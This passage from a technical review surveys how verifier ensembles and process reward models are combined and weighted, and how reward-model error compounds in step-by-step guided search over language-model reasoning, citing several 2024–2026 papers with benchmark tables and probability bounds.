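In its last step, FUSE applies Bayes' rule to three verifiers at a time, which avoids multiplying dozens of factors that may not be independent. It averages the resulting probabilities over all triplets (5,456 for 33 verifiers) and treats the averages as provisional labels. It then chooses the weights on the original scores that best reproduce these labels, and returns the solution with the highest weighted score. FUSE can fit the weights separately for each question, so a verifier that is good at chemistry and bad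 at algebra can have different weights for chemistry and algebra questions.

### What weighting adds

Lee, Ma and colleagues ran both methods on Saad-Falcon and colleagues' data. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly when Llama 3.3 70B generated 100 solutions per question. Weaver had labels for 5% of the questions.

| Questions | Majority vote | Plain average | Weaver | FUSE | Coverage |
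|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 47.4 | 60.1 | 66.4 | 66.8 | 81.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 49.5 | 57.6 | 64.1 | 64.4 | 75.3 |
| MATH-500 | 82.4 | 92.4 | 93.4 | 92.8 | 98.6 |
| MMLU, college level | 84.1 | 92.4 | 94.9 | 94.1 | 96.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | 74.4 | 87.0 | 90.2 | 91.4 | 92.0 |

Much of the improvement over a majority vote comes from using many verifiers. On MATH-500, a plain average of the verifiers provides 10 of the 11 points that Weaver gains over a majority vote. Weights matter more on GPQA's difficult science questions, where they add over six points. Saad-Falcon and colleagues' main table shows Weaver with a much larger advantage over the plain average, partly because the average in that table includes only ten reward models, chosen for their rank on a public leaderboard. That average scored 75.4% on MATH-500, lower than the accuracy of the first sample.

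The rerun also corrected typing errors in that table, lowering Weaver's score on GPQA Diamond from 72.1% to 64.1%. Weaver's average over four sets of questions therefore falls from 87.7% to about 86%, which puts it slightly below o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from early 2025, instead of slightly above.

With an 8-billion-parameter generator and only reward models as verifiers, much more of the gap remained. The best method answered 47.1% of the GPQA questions correctly, while coverage was 95.2%. Coverage is inflated on multiple-choice questions, since 100 samples are likely to include a lucky guess. Across both generators, Weaver and FUSE each scored higher than the other in five of the ten settings.

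Labels can hurt performance if they come from the wrong questions. One test set mixed 100 questions from each of the five sources. With labels only for GPQA questions and the smaller generator, Weaver scored 58.4% on this set, the plain average 64.2% and FUSE 65.2%. Weaver also scored below the plain average when its labels came from all five sources.

On harder questions, the gains were small. Lee, Ma and colleagues used 649 expert-level questions from *Humanity's Last Exam* for which at least one of 50 solutions by Gemini 3 Pro was correct, so a perfect verifier would score 100%. Choosing a solution at random scored 52.1%. With seven verifiers, the plain average scored 51.4%, Weaver 51.2% and FUSE 54.3%. The best single verifier, GPT-5.2, scored 53.5%. The differences between these scores are small enough that they may be partly due to chance.

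A plain average of nine verifiers did as well as FUSE on 123 problems adapted from those proposed for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Both scored 63.8%, ahead of Weaver at 62.1% and the best single verifier at 59.7%. The verifiers were all only slightly better than chance, about equally accurate, and nearly independent given the correct answer. Equal weights are close to ideal under these conditions, and estimating the weights can only add error.

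Running 33 large verifiers takes a lot of computation, so Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a network of about 400 million parameters to predict Weaver's probabilities. The network reduced the computation for verification by up to 99.97%. When trained on 80% of a benchmark's questions, it scored 91.4% on MATH-500 and 87.8% on MMLU-Pro, about two points below the full system. When trained on 5% of them, it scored 78.4% and 69.2%, about the same as taking the first sample. The network therefore saves computation only after the full ensemble has scored many similar questions, and it may fail on new kinds of questions.

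### More models or more opinions from one

Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that adding scores from different verifiers helped much more than adding scores from the same one. They compared one score from the best verifier with five scores from that verifier, each using a different prompt, and with one score from each of the five best verifiers. They used the known answers to pick the best verifiers.

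| Scores combined | MATH-500 | GPQA | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best reward model, one score | 94.4 | 58.4 | 81.8 |
| Best reward model, five prompts | 93.2 | 55.3 | 82.5 |
| Five best reward models | 95.4 | 64.1 | 87.3 |
| Best judge, one score | 90.2 | 61.1 | 79.5 |
| Best judge, five prompts | 88.1 | 57.2 | 80.8 |
| Five best judges | 93.4 | 65.2 | 85.4 |

The paper's text describes small average gains from repeated scoring, but the table shows a loss on two of the three sets for both kinds of verifier. To explain this, Lee, Ma and colleagues argue that the average of many scores from one verifier approaches that verifier's expected score, which is no more accurate on average than a single score. This argument is about accepting or rejecting single solutions, and they acknowledge that ranking is different. Averaging does make a judge's rankings more reliable when its scores vary at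 random.

*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to compare pairs of complete agent runs on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. Averaging 16 evaluations raised the share of pairs ranked correctly from 74.7% to 77.5%.

Their main change is in how they read the score. An ordinary judge writes a whole number, and two candidates often get the same one. Kwok and colleagues instead use the probability that the model assigns to each possible score:

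R = Σ p(v) × v

with the sum running over all possible scores v. If a judge gives one run a 5 with probability 0.9 and a 4 otherwise, and another run a 5 with probability 0.6 and a 4 otherwise, both get a 5 from an ordinary judge. Their expected scores are 4.9 and 4.6. Ordinary scoring produced ties in 26.7% of comparisons, and expected scores produced none.

Expected scores can break ties between runs, but they sometimes favor the worse run. On one database task, an ordinary judge ranked the better run higher 12 times in 100 and tied the other 88. Expected scores on a 20-point scale ranked the better run higher 77 times and the worse run higher 23 times. With its ties settled by coin flips, the ordinary judge would have been right about 56 times, so expected scores raised the number of correct rankings from about 56 to 77.

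Kwok and colleagues also ask the judge three narrower questions: whether the run meets the task's requirements, whether its output has the expected form, and whether its logs are free of errors. The judge ranked 75.2% to 76.4% of pairs correctly using any one question alone, and 78.3% using the average of all three. With all three techniques, a judge older and smaller than GPT-5.5 chose among five GPT-5.5 runs per task. This raised GPT-5.5's success rate from 83.1% to 86.5%, while perfect choices would have raised it to 92.1%.

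Lifshitz and colleagues' multi-agent verification also divides the work into narrower questions, but spreads it over several models. Each "aspect verifier" is a language model prompted with what to check, such as the mathematics or the units, and how to check it, such as step by step. It answers only true or false, which avoids the problem of combining scores on different scales. All votes count equally, and the program returns the solution with the most approvals. Equal voting is a weakness when a verifier's check doesn't apply to the problem. In one of the paper's examples, the verifier for unit conversions approves a wrong solution because the problem contains no units.

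They tested eight generators on four sets of questions, with 16 solutions per question. The method beat best-of-16 with a reward model in 21 of the 32 combinations, tied in five and lost in six. It beat a majority vote in 25, and five of its six losses were with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Each test had only 100 or 300 questions, so many of these differences could be due to chance. The researchers had also used other questions to choose the aspect verifiers for each subject. When Saad-Falcon and colleagues used a single model for all the aspects, the method averaged 71.6%, just below a majority vote at 72.2%, which again suggests that different prompts are a weak substitute for different models.

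### Complete solutions, not prefixes

Researchers have tested all these methods mainly on complete solutions. Even the process reward models in Weaver's list contribute one score per complete solution. The results therefore support weighted combinations for best-of-N, but they don't show whether these combinations would help choose which partial solutions to drop during search.

Weights learned on finished solutions may not suit partial ones. A judge that is good at checking final answers may be poor at judging a first step, so a search would need new estimates for different depths. It would also have less data for those estimates, because Weaver and FUSE used 50 or 100 solutions per question, while a beam may hold only a handful of prefixes. Running dozens of verifiers at every node would also take a lot of compute.

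Kwok and colleagues scored prefixes, both to track agents' progress and to reward a robot's intermediate steps during training. On Terminal-Bench, the scores tended to rise with the number of steps. The average rank correlation was 0.85 in successful runs and 0.77 in failed ones, so a rising score is weak evidence that a run will succeed.

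## How reward error compounds as the search tree deepens

Best-of-N relies on the verifier for one choice, made after the generator has finished. A search over unfinished solutions relies on it at every step. A greedy search keeps a single prefix, so it succeeds only if every choice leaves it with a viable prefix, one from which the generator can still reach the right answer. Its chance of success over T steps is a product:

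s₁ × s₂ × … × s_T

Here sₜ is the probability that the search keeps a viable prefix at step t, given that it had one at step t − 1.

### Ten choices in a row

In the example from the earlier sections, one good candidate leads each bad one by two standard deviations of the noise in a single score. The table covers ten repetitions of that choice, each with new candidates and new errors.

| Bad candidates | Score used | One correct choice | Ten correct choices |
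|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One reward model | 92% | 44% |
| 3 | One reward model | 82% | 14% |
| 7 | One reward model | 71% | 3% |
| 1 | Mean of four, error correlation 0.5 | 96% | 69% |
| 7 | Mean of four, error correlation 0.5 | 84% | 18% |

A small improvement in the accuracy of each choice makes a large difference over ten choices. With one bad candidate, the ensemble raises the chance of being right by four percentage points for one choice and by 25 for the whole search. Even a search that is right 99% of the time at each step completes 100 steps without an error only 37% of the time.

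These figures depend on simplifying assumptions, including that errors are independent from step to step. In practice, a reward model that misjudges a method is likely to misjudge it again at the next step, so failures cluster on certain questions. In the extreme case, the search would fail on the same 8% of questions at every step, and its success rate would stay at 92% however many steps it took.

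The table also assumes that the generator always offers a viable step. If it does so only 90% of the time, the 44% in the first row drops to 15%.

Finally, the table assumes that a bad choice is permanent, although generators sometimes correct their mistakes. If a search that has gone wrong had a 20% chance of recovering at each later step, about 73% of all searches would end on a good path, rather than 44%.

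### Why search step by step at all

Despite these odds, a step-by-step search can do far better than best-of-N when complete solutions are rarely right. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, the generator gets each one right half the time, and any wrong step makes the final answer wrong. Only one complete solution in 1,024 is correct. Best-of-8 would sample a correct one less than 1% of the time, so it would nearly always fail even with a perfect verifier.

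A greedy search with eight candidates per step also generates 80 steps. With the noisy verifier from the example, it picks a good step about 96% of the time and gets all ten steps right about 64% of the time. Compounding therefore does not always make guided search worse than best-of-N. Which method does better depends on whether the generator or the verifier is weaker.

### A guaranteed rate of failure

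In *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, Joo and Klabjan (2026) derive limits on how often a guided search can survive. They split each score into a true value, a bias and random noise, as in the earlier section on selection. The noise is normal with standard deviation σ and independent between prefixes.

Suppose a greedy search must choose among n viable prefixes and m non-viable ones. Let Γ be the largest lead that any viable prefix has over any non-viable one before noise. Their Theorem 1 states that for any number λ,

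P(search picks a non-viable prefix) ≥ Φ(λ/σ)ⁿ × [1 − Φ((Γ + λ)/σ)ᵐ]

To prove the bound, we set a cutoff λ above the highest noise-free score of any viable prefix. All viable prefixes score below the cutoff with probability at least Φ(λ/σ)ⁿ, and at least one non-viable prefix scores above it with probability at least the bracketed term. If both happen, a non-viable prefix has the top score. The noise is independent, so the probability of both is at least the product of these two bounds. This holds for every λ, so we can choose the λ that gives the highest bound.

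In the running example, Γ = 2, σ = 1 and n = 1. With one bad candidate, the best choice is λ = −1, which gives a lower bound of 2.5% on the failure rate, while the true rate is 8%. With seven bad candidates, the bound is 12% and the true rate is 29%. The theorem therefore proves that some failure is unavoidable but underestimates the failure rate.

Corollary 3 extends this to a whole search. If δₜ is the guaranteed failure rate at step t, then

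P(prefix still viable after T steps) ≤ E[(1 − δ₁)(1 − δ₂) … (1 − δ_T)]

The expectation is needed because each δₜ depends on the text generated so far. Over ten steps, the corollary gives an upper bound on survival of 77% with one bad candidate and 27% with seven. The actual rates are 44% and 3%.

Joo and Klabjan use the literal definition of viability, under which almost every prefix is viable, as an earlier section explained. But the theorems are informative only if "non-viable" means that the generator is very unlikely to recover, and under that definition a wrong choice is harmful but not strictly irreversible.

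### Why more candidates both help and harm

Joo and Klabjan's Theorem 2 also accounts for the generator. A step can fail because none of the N candidates is viable, or because a non-viable candidate outranks all the viable ones. Sampling more candidates makes the first kind of failure rarer, but it also adds non-viable candidates, any of which might score highly by chance. A weak generator makes both kinds of failure more likely because fewer of its candidates are viable.

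The table shows both effects when each candidate has a 10% chance of being viable. The scores are as in the running example.

| Candidates | None is viable | A viable one is outranked | The search picks a viable one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0% | 10% |
| 4 | 66% | 5% | 29% |
| 16 | 19% | 20% | 61% |
| 64 | 0.1% | 13% | 87% |

Outranking becomes a serious problem at 16 candidates, but the overall success rate keeps rising. More candidates keep helping when scores like these contain only normal noise (see the section on selection).

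Adding candidates lowers the success rate only if the reward model consistently overrates some bad steps. In that section's example, where 1% of answers are overrated, the success rate was 73% with four candidates, 88% with ten and 72% with 32. If a search must make that choice correctly ten times in a row, the rates fall to 5%, 28% and 4%. The best number of candidates is still about ten, but using too few or too many now reduces the success rate by a much larger proportion.

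### What a wider beam changes

A beam search that keeps w prefixes loses its last viable prefix only when at least w non-viable prefixes outrank every viable one. Joo and Klabjan's bound for beams has the same form as Theorem 1, but replaces the bracketed term with the probability that at least w non-viable prefixes exceed the cutoff.

Suppose one viable prefix competes with seven others at each step. A greedy search keeps it 71% of the time, a beam of two 87% and a beam of four 97%. The chance that it survives ten such steps is 3% with greedy search, 24% with a beam of two and 70% with a beam of four.

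Real beams gain less than this, partly because they split their samples among several prefixes. With eight candidates per step, a greedy search samples eight continuations of one prefix, while a beam of four samples two continuations of each prefix. If half the continuations of a viable prefix are viable, the chance that none of the sampled ones is viable is 0.4% with eight samples and 25% with two, so the beam depends on having more than one viable prefix.

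The calculation also treats the scores of different prefixes as independent, but the prefixes in a beam often have a common ancestor and similar wording. If the reward model overrates one mistaken idea, it may overrate four versions of it at once. Joo and Klabjan acknowledge that their noise model omits shared errors, and they address the problem with maximin selection, which favours dissimilar prefixes.

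They also showed experimentally how far the simple product can be from actual results. They added random noise to every step score in an ordinary beam search on 100 MATH problems, using a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen generator and a reward model of the same size. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 lowered accuracy by 12.7% in relative terms, and noise with a standard deviation of 3 lowered it by 16.9%. From the reported starting accuracy of 71%, those are falls to 62% and 59%. This reward model's scores normally lie between 0 and 1, so noise of this size should make the ranking nearly random.

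This generator solves about 70% of MATH problems without any search, so most of its prefixes are probably viable and most pruning mistakes do no harm. Nearly random pruning would have ruined the search if most candidates had been dead ends. The ten-step example is closer to a hard problem, where good steps are rare.

### Small errors that add up

In *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) study a method that samples each step with probability proportional to the generator's own probability times the step's score, rather than keeping the highest-scoring step. If the scores are exact values and answers are either right or wrong, this method produces correct solutions in the same proportions as the generator would if it discarded all its wrong ones. It is also much faster than waiting for the generator to produce a correct solution unaided.

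The first counterexample uses sequences of the letters a, b and c. The generator picks each letter a third of the time, and a sequence is correct if it contains no c. Without guidance, about one in 3,300 sequences of 20 letters is correct. With exact scores, the program never picks c and picks a and b equally often.

Now suppose the scorer overrates every prefix that ends in *a* by 10%. The program then picks *a* with probability 1.1/2.1, or 52.4%, instead of 50%. In a sequence of 100 letters, it writes about 52 *a*'s instead of 50. Chance alone typically moves the count by five, so the error is hard to see. In a sequence of 10,000 letters, the program writes about 5,238 *a*'s instead of 5,000, and chance moves the count by only about 50, so the error is unmistakable.

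The shift grows in proportion to the number of steps, while random variation grows only with the square root of that number. The effect on individual sequences is even larger. A particular sequence with equal numbers of a and b appears 89% as often as it should at 100 letters, but about 1/85,000 as often at 10,000 letters.

Every sequence in this example is still correct, so the error does not matter to someone who needs just one right answer. But it distorts which correct sequences appear, which matters when a program needs varied solutions or when the neglected sequences are better in some way the scorer does not measure.

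The second counterexample does reduce the reward. The generator writes 0s and 1s with equal probability, and the reward is the share of 1s. The program should pick 1s about 73% of the time. But the scorer gives each prefix the value it had before its latest symbol was added. Although no score is wrong by more than a factor of two, two prefixes that differ only in their last symbol get the same score, so the program picks 1s only half the time, as it would with no scorer.

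A reward model could behave like this if it gave a bad step a low score only once the consequences appeared on the next line. By then, the program would already have committed to a prefix. A beam search that had kept both prefixes could use the late score to choose between them. Lookahead search could too, because it scores a prefix after the generator has written a little more. VGB, a method from Rohatgi and colleagues, instead lets the program go back and remove steps.

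Another experiment used a network trained to estimate values, on a task designed so that the value is very hard to learn at many positions but easy to read off at later ones. VGB found correct sequences in less time than step-by-step sampling, and its advantage grew with sequence length.

### When the errors cancel

Errors do not build up in this way if the scores are consistent with one another. A prefix's score must equal the average score of its possible next prefixes, weighted by the generator's probabilities:

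V(p) = Σ G(s | p) × V(p + s)

Here p is a prefix, s runs over the possible next steps, and p + s is the prefix with s added. When this holds everywhere, the probability of picking step s is G(s | p) × V(p + s)/V(p). Multiplying these probabilities along a whole solution y cancels all the intermediate scores, which leaves

P(y) = G(y) × V(y)/V(question)

Only the scores at the two ends of a search path matter. The scores are in effect exact values for a slightly different goal, so the search optimizes for that goal, and its error relative to that goal doesn't grow with each step.

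Overrating the letter a breaks this rule. Suppose the true value is 0.6 after a or b and 0 after c, so the prefix before them has a true value of 0.4. The scorer gives the three continuations 0.66, 0.6 and 0, which average 0.42. But it scores the prefix itself at 0.40, or at 0.44 if the prefix also ends in a, and neither score matches that average.

Rohatgi and colleagues prove that if no score is wrong by more than a factor κ, errors in consistent scores change the probability of any outcome by at most √(2 log κ), apart from a sampling error that more computation can reduce. For 10% errors, this bound is 0.44 for solutions of any length. Without consistency, their general bound is T times as large for a solution of T steps, so with 10% errors it exceeds 1 and is uninformative for solutions of three or more steps.

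Networks trained on rollouts, like most of the value models in the earlier sections, are not necessarily consistent. Scores computed by comparing two generators are automatically consistent. Each step multiplies the score by the step's probability under a specially trained generator, divided by its probability under the original generator. Rohatgi and colleagues suggest that this consistency explains why earlier researchers found such scores more effective for guiding single steps, though the scores may be harder to learn.

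This protection applies to drawing steps in proportion to their scores. Beam search, which keeps only the top-scoring prefixes, can fail even when every score is exact. In another example from the paper, solutions have 20 binary digits. If the first digit is 1, the reward is always 1/512. If it is 0, the reward is 1 when the last ten digits are all 0, and 0 otherwise. An unguided generator gets those ten digits right once in 1,024 attempts, so starting with 0 has an average reward of 1/1,024, half that of starting with 1. Even a beam of 512 prefixes fills with prefixes that start with 1 and ends with a reward of 1/512. Proportional sampling starts with 0 a third of the time, and the scores then guide it to the full reward.

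The example depends on partial credit. If answers are either right or wrong, a prefix's value is the average of the values of its next prefixes, so at least one of them is as valuable as the prefix. If a correct answer exists, a greedy search that considers every possible next step and uses exact values therefore keeps its value above zero and ends with a correct answer. On such problems, failures come from wrong scores or from good steps that the generator did not produce.

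### Two meanings of "deeper"

Papers sometimes describe guided search as less reliable at greater depth. This can refer to the accuracy of a single score or to the chance that the search is already on a wrong path, and the two usually move in opposite directions as depth increases.

A single score tends to be least reliable at early steps, when the answer is still far away. The correlations that Cinquin and colleagues measured fit this pattern. But if the search cannot recover dropped prefixes, the risk that it has dropped every viable one can only grow with each cut. Suppose a greedy search makes the right choice 80% of the time at step 1, and this rate rises by two percentage points at each later step.

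| Step | Right choice at this step | Still on a viable path |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 84% | 55% |
| 5 | 88% | 42% |
| 7 | 92% | 35% |
| 10 | 98% | 31% |

The search makes its most reliable choices at step 10, but by then it is least likely to still be on a viable path. Most of these losses happen in the early steps. If the search kept every branch for the first three steps, it would finish on a viable path 55% of the time instead of 31%, but it would need more computation.

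Joo and Klabjan blur this distinction in their abstract. They write that non-viable prefixes become more likely to get spuriously high scores as reasoning gets deeper, yet in their model they assume that noise and bias never increase from one step to the next. They base this on other researchers' findings, not their own measurements. Their proofs do not depend on this assumption, because the product shrinks with every step that has some risk of failure.

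### An older result from game-playing programs

In programs that play board games, depth is the number of moves the program looks ahead before it scores a position. The standard method, minimax, scores the positions at that depth and works backwards, taking the highest score where the program moves and the lowest where its opponent moves. Programmers expected deeper search to improve play.

In the early 1980s, Beal, Nau and Pearl found artificial games in which searching deeper made play worse, an effect known as pathology. Selecting among noisy scores can cause this. Suppose a position has only two moves, both losing, and the program independently mistakes each for a win 10% of the time. It then mistakes the position itself for a win 19% of the time, because an error on either move is enough.

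Later work found that pathology depends on the structure of the game. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) reports that it is strongest when each position allows many moves, neighbouring positions have unrelated values and the scores are coarse. Making sibling positions similar was enough to remove it in some models. *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax* (Abramson, 2013; first presented in 1985) reports pathology when a program could recognise wins only at the bottom of the tree, but not when it could also recognise them higher up. Pathology is uncommon in real games, although some parts of chess show it. *Research Re* (2024) cites several studies in which deeper search was associated with better play.

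Minimax search and guided reasoning both repeatedly select the extremes of imperfect scores. But a minimax program looks ahead to choose one move and can search again from the new position, whereas a greedy or beam search permanently discards prefixes. The compounding in this section therefore comes from committing too often, rather than from looking too far ahead as in minimax pathology. Looking ahead may well help a reasoning search, because scores tend to become more accurate near the answer. Neighbouring prefixes also share most of their text, so their values are probably related, which makes the classic form of pathology less likely.

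The lack of an opponent is a weaker reason to dismiss the comparison, since researchers have also observed pathology in single-player searches. Nguyen and Ramanujan showed that pathology can also occur in Monte Carlo tree search, even with perfect scores. Their theorem covers two-player games in which a single wrong move loses, and it requires a very large exploration weight c, at least 330 for a search of 100 nodes. At that setting the program explores almost evenly and averages good and bad continuations. Their experiments also found pathology in a range of artificial games, all with two players.

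## What happens when guided search is given more computation

With a larger computation budget, a search considers more candidates, so the reward model is more likely to overrate a bad one. In several experiments, search guided by step scores beat plain sampling at small budgets but lost its advantage as the budget grew, while in others the advantage lasted. Much of the disagreement comes from how researchers counted the budget and what they measured.

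### The budget curves of 2024

In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues compared best-of-N, beam search and lookahead search with budgets of up to 256 solutions per question. The generator was Google's PaLM 2-S*, and the test set was 500 MATH questions. They first trained a PRM on PRM800K, but even best-of-N easily exploited its mistakes, perhaps because the solutions in that dataset came from GPT-4 rather than PaLM 2-S*. They then trained another PRM on rollouts from their own generator, so its scores estimated the generator's chance of reaching a correct answer from each step.

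Computation was measured in complete solutions. A beam search that samples N candidates per round generates about as much text as N complete solutions, so it counts as N. Lookahead search with k further steps per candidate counts as N(k + 1).

Beam search clearly beat best-of-N at small budgets, but its lead shrank as the budget grew, and at large budgets it often did worse. Lookahead search usually did worst. Snell and colleagues sorted the questions into five equal groups by how often the generator solved them. On the two easiest groups, beam search became less accurate as its budget grew from 4 to 256, while best-of-N did not. On the next two, beam search stayed ahead of best-of-N. Neither method made much progress on the hardest group.

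Some solutions from the search showed signs of overoptimisation. A few ended in repetitive steps that added almost nothing, and others were only one or two steps long. Snell and colleagues suggest that lookahead search did badly because it optimises the scores most strongly, but they also point to the extra computation it uses. Their comparison can't separate the two explanations, because lookahead also reduces the number of candidates. With a budget of 256 and three steps of lookahead, the search can consider only 64 candidates per round.

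Choosing the best method for each difficulty group nearly matched best-of-64 with a budget of 16. However, sorting the questions by difficulty took 2,048 samples per question, eight times the largest search budget, and the comparison did not count these samples. Sorting by the PRM's average score instead of the known answers lost some of the benefit at large budgets.

### A threshold of 90% accuracy

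Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, asked how accurate a scorer must be before tree search is worth using. The generator, CodeLlama-13B, wrote database queries and, for GSM8K problems, short Python programs. To control the scorer's accuracy, the researchers computed each program's true score s from the known answer, then gave the search s with probability τ and 1 − s otherwise.

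Tree search did worse than ranking finished programs when τ was 0.8 or lower. At 0.9 it improved sharply and did better than ranking. It was also at least 10 to 20 times slower, mainly because the generator had to complete many partial programs.

The way this search combined scores helps explain the threshold. It completed each partial program several times and gave the new step the highest score that any completion received. On the mathematics problems, s is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose a step is hopeless and all five of its completions are wrong. The step still gets a perfect score if the scorer inverts even one of them:

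1 − τ⁵

The chance that a wrong step gets at least one favorable score out of five is 67% at scorer accuracy τ = 0.8 and 41% at τ = 0.9. Averaging the five scores would give that step an expected score of only 0.2 or 0.1, respectively. The 90% threshold therefore depends partly on this search rule, and another tree search could need more or less accuracy. The simulated errors were also independent, whereas a real scorer tends to repeat its mistakes.

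Most real scorers of the time were not accurate enough. GPT-4-Turbo gave the correct program the higher score in about 76% of pairs on both sets of database questions and in 93.8% on GSM8K. CodeLlama-13B, scoring output like its own, did so in 62.2% of pairs on GSM8K. Giving the scorers the results of running each program raised their accuracy by up to 30 points on database queries and 8 on mathematics, but tree search with these scorers still did almost no better than ranking.

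### An early lead that reverses

In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) tested beam search on GSM8K and MATH as the number of finished solutions increased from one to 32. They used two open generators, Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B, and two scorers. One scorer was an outcome-supervised value model trained on solutions from the same generator, and the other was a PRM trained on the public Math-Shepherd labels. The search sampled eight candidates for every prefix it kept, so each cut removed seven eighths of the candidates.

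The comparison measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct solution, rather than the accuracy of a chosen answer. On GSM8K, PRM-guided search led ordinary sampling by more than 20 points when each produced one solution. By the time each had produced 16, repeated sampling was ahead, and at 32 it led by about 5 points. On MATH, repeated sampling overtook value-guided search at four solutions.

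The table shows the search's coverage minus that of repeated sampling, in percentage points, for DeepSeekMath. MATH problems range from level 1, the easiest, to level 5. For the last two rows, the researchers excluded all problems of the tested level from training.

| Problems | Value model, 1 solution | Value model, 32 solutions | PRM, 1 solution | PRM, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
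| Level 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 5 | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 4, not in training | +14.1 | −25.8 | +8.1 | −46.1 |
| Level 5, not in training | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

The deficit at 32 solutions generally grows with difficulty, and the value model does even worse on a difficulty level absent from its training data. Sampling more candidates while keeping eight prefixes did not help either and sometimes lowered coverage.

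These comparisons match the number of finished solutions, not the amount of text generated. The search generates eight candidates for each kept prefix, so it produces about eight times as much text as repeated sampling. Its early lead therefore takes about eight times the computation, and best-of-8 would be a fairer comparison for one finished beam. At the other end of the table, the search does worse than 32 samples despite generating about as much text as 256 samples.

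Coverage is also a poor predictor of which method returns the right answer more often. Suppose repeated sampling covers 90% of questions and a scorer picks a correct solution for two thirds of those, giving 60% accuracy. A search might cover only 75%, but if most of its finished solutions to those questions are correct, the scorer might succeed on 88% of them, giving 66% accuracy. Coverage is the right measure where a perfect check exists, as with formal proofs.

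### Who is to blame for the failures?

Yu and colleagues then asked whether failed searches had run out of good candidates or discarded them. They examined value-guided searches that kept eight of 64 candidates at each step. They ran four rollouts from each candidate on GSM8K and 16 on MATH, and called a candidate valid if any rollout reached the right answer. They attributed a failure to selection if a step had valid candidates but the search kept none of them, and to the generator if no candidate was valid.

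Selection accounted for 77% to 89% of the failures, depending on the generator and the problems. A separate test of the first cut, with up to 256 candidates, also suggests that selection is the main problem. As the number of candidates grew, a perfect selector would have kept a valid prefix on more questions, but the actual scorers improved only slightly, stalled or got worse.

However, the labelling method makes selection look worse than it is. On MATH, 64 candidate prefixes with 16 rollouts each add up to 1,024 further attempts at the question, and a single success is enough to attribute a failed search to selection instead of generation. Suppose every prefix has a success rate of only 0.5% per rollout. About five rollouts will succeed, so about five prefixes will count as valid. An exact value model would give all 64 the same score. If the search then kept eight at random, it would miss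 all five valid ones about half the time, and the failure would be attributed to the scorer even though its scores were correct.

Yu and colleagues found that selection failures were most common when few candidates were valid, which is when this problem is most serious. The scorers probably caused many failures, but the 77% to 89% figure doesn't measure how many a better scorer could have prevented.

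### The same accuracy for more tokens

Cinquin and colleagues measured the accuracy of the chosen answer on their 23 problem sets. The table compares their highest best-of-8 result, covered in an earlier section, with several tree searches that used the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen generator and PRM.

| Method | Mean accuracy | Generated tokens, relative to best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8, last step's score | 72.7% | 1 |
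| Greedy, 6 candidates per step | 71.6% | 0.7 |
| Greedy, 20 candidates per step | 71.2% | 2.3 |
| Greedy, adaptive number of candidates | 71.4% | 1.7 |
| Beam of four prefixes | 71.8% | 2.5 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% | 11 |
| Best-first search | 46.0% | 8 |

No tree search did significantly better than best-of-8. All the greedy versions did significantly worse, while beam search and Monte Carlo tree search did not. Most of the tree searches also used more tokens than best-of-8, but greedy search with six candidates used about a third fewer and scored only about one point lower.

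The researchers' own adaptive version keeps sampling at each step until the expected improvement in the best score no longer justifies another candidate. This makes it better at finding high-scoring steps, but it did not help, which suggests that the scores were the weak point. Best-first search always extends the highest-scoring prefix anywhere in the tree. It reached a final answer only 53% of the time, probably because it kept returning to short prefixes.

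The average for Monte Carlo tree search depends heavily on one problem set. On the science and mathematics questions of MMLU, it scored 31.7%, against 74.0% for best-of-8. Over the other 22 sets, it averages 73.0%, about the same as best-of-8 at 72.6%, but it uses eleven times as many tokens. It is the only tree-search method in the table that doesn't score unfinished solutions, because it completes every rollout and scores the result.

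This experiment tested one generator and one PRM at essentially one compute budget. Greedy search was the only method run at two fixed sizes, and more than tripling its tokens did not improve its accuracy. The results show that guided search was a poor use of computation at this scale, but not how its accuracy changes over a wide range of budgets.

*Training Vision-Language Process Reward Models for Test-Time Scaling in Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) reports a similar weakness in greedy search on problems with images. Greedy search was the worst of three ways to use a PRM, and on one set of algorithmic puzzles it could do worse than the generator alone. Scoring each whole solution in one pass beat greedy search by 4% to 9% on two puzzle sets with a Qwen generator.

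### Do scores get worse further from the answer?

Cinquin and colleagues argue that PRMs become less reliable at early steps, because the correlation mentioned earlier falls from about 0.5 near the end of a solution to about 0.37 ten steps before the end. The correlation would also fall with exact values, and a short calculation shows how large that fall can be.

Let Y be 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let V be a prefix's exact value. V is the average of Y over everything that could follow, so the covariance of V and Y equals the variance of V. Their correlation is therefore

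SD(V) / SD(Y)

where SD is the standard deviation. Suppose half of all solutions end correctly, so SD(Y) is 0.5. If half of the early prefixes have a value of 0.3 and the rest 0.7, SD(V) is 0.2 and the correlation is only 0.4. At the end of the solution, V equals Y and the correlation is 1.

Even a nearly perfect scorer could have a correlation of 0.37 at an early step. Near the end, exact values would have a correlation close to 1, so the PRM's 0.5 is good evidence that it misjudges nearly finished solutions. The data give weaker evidence that its judgment gets worse farther from the end.

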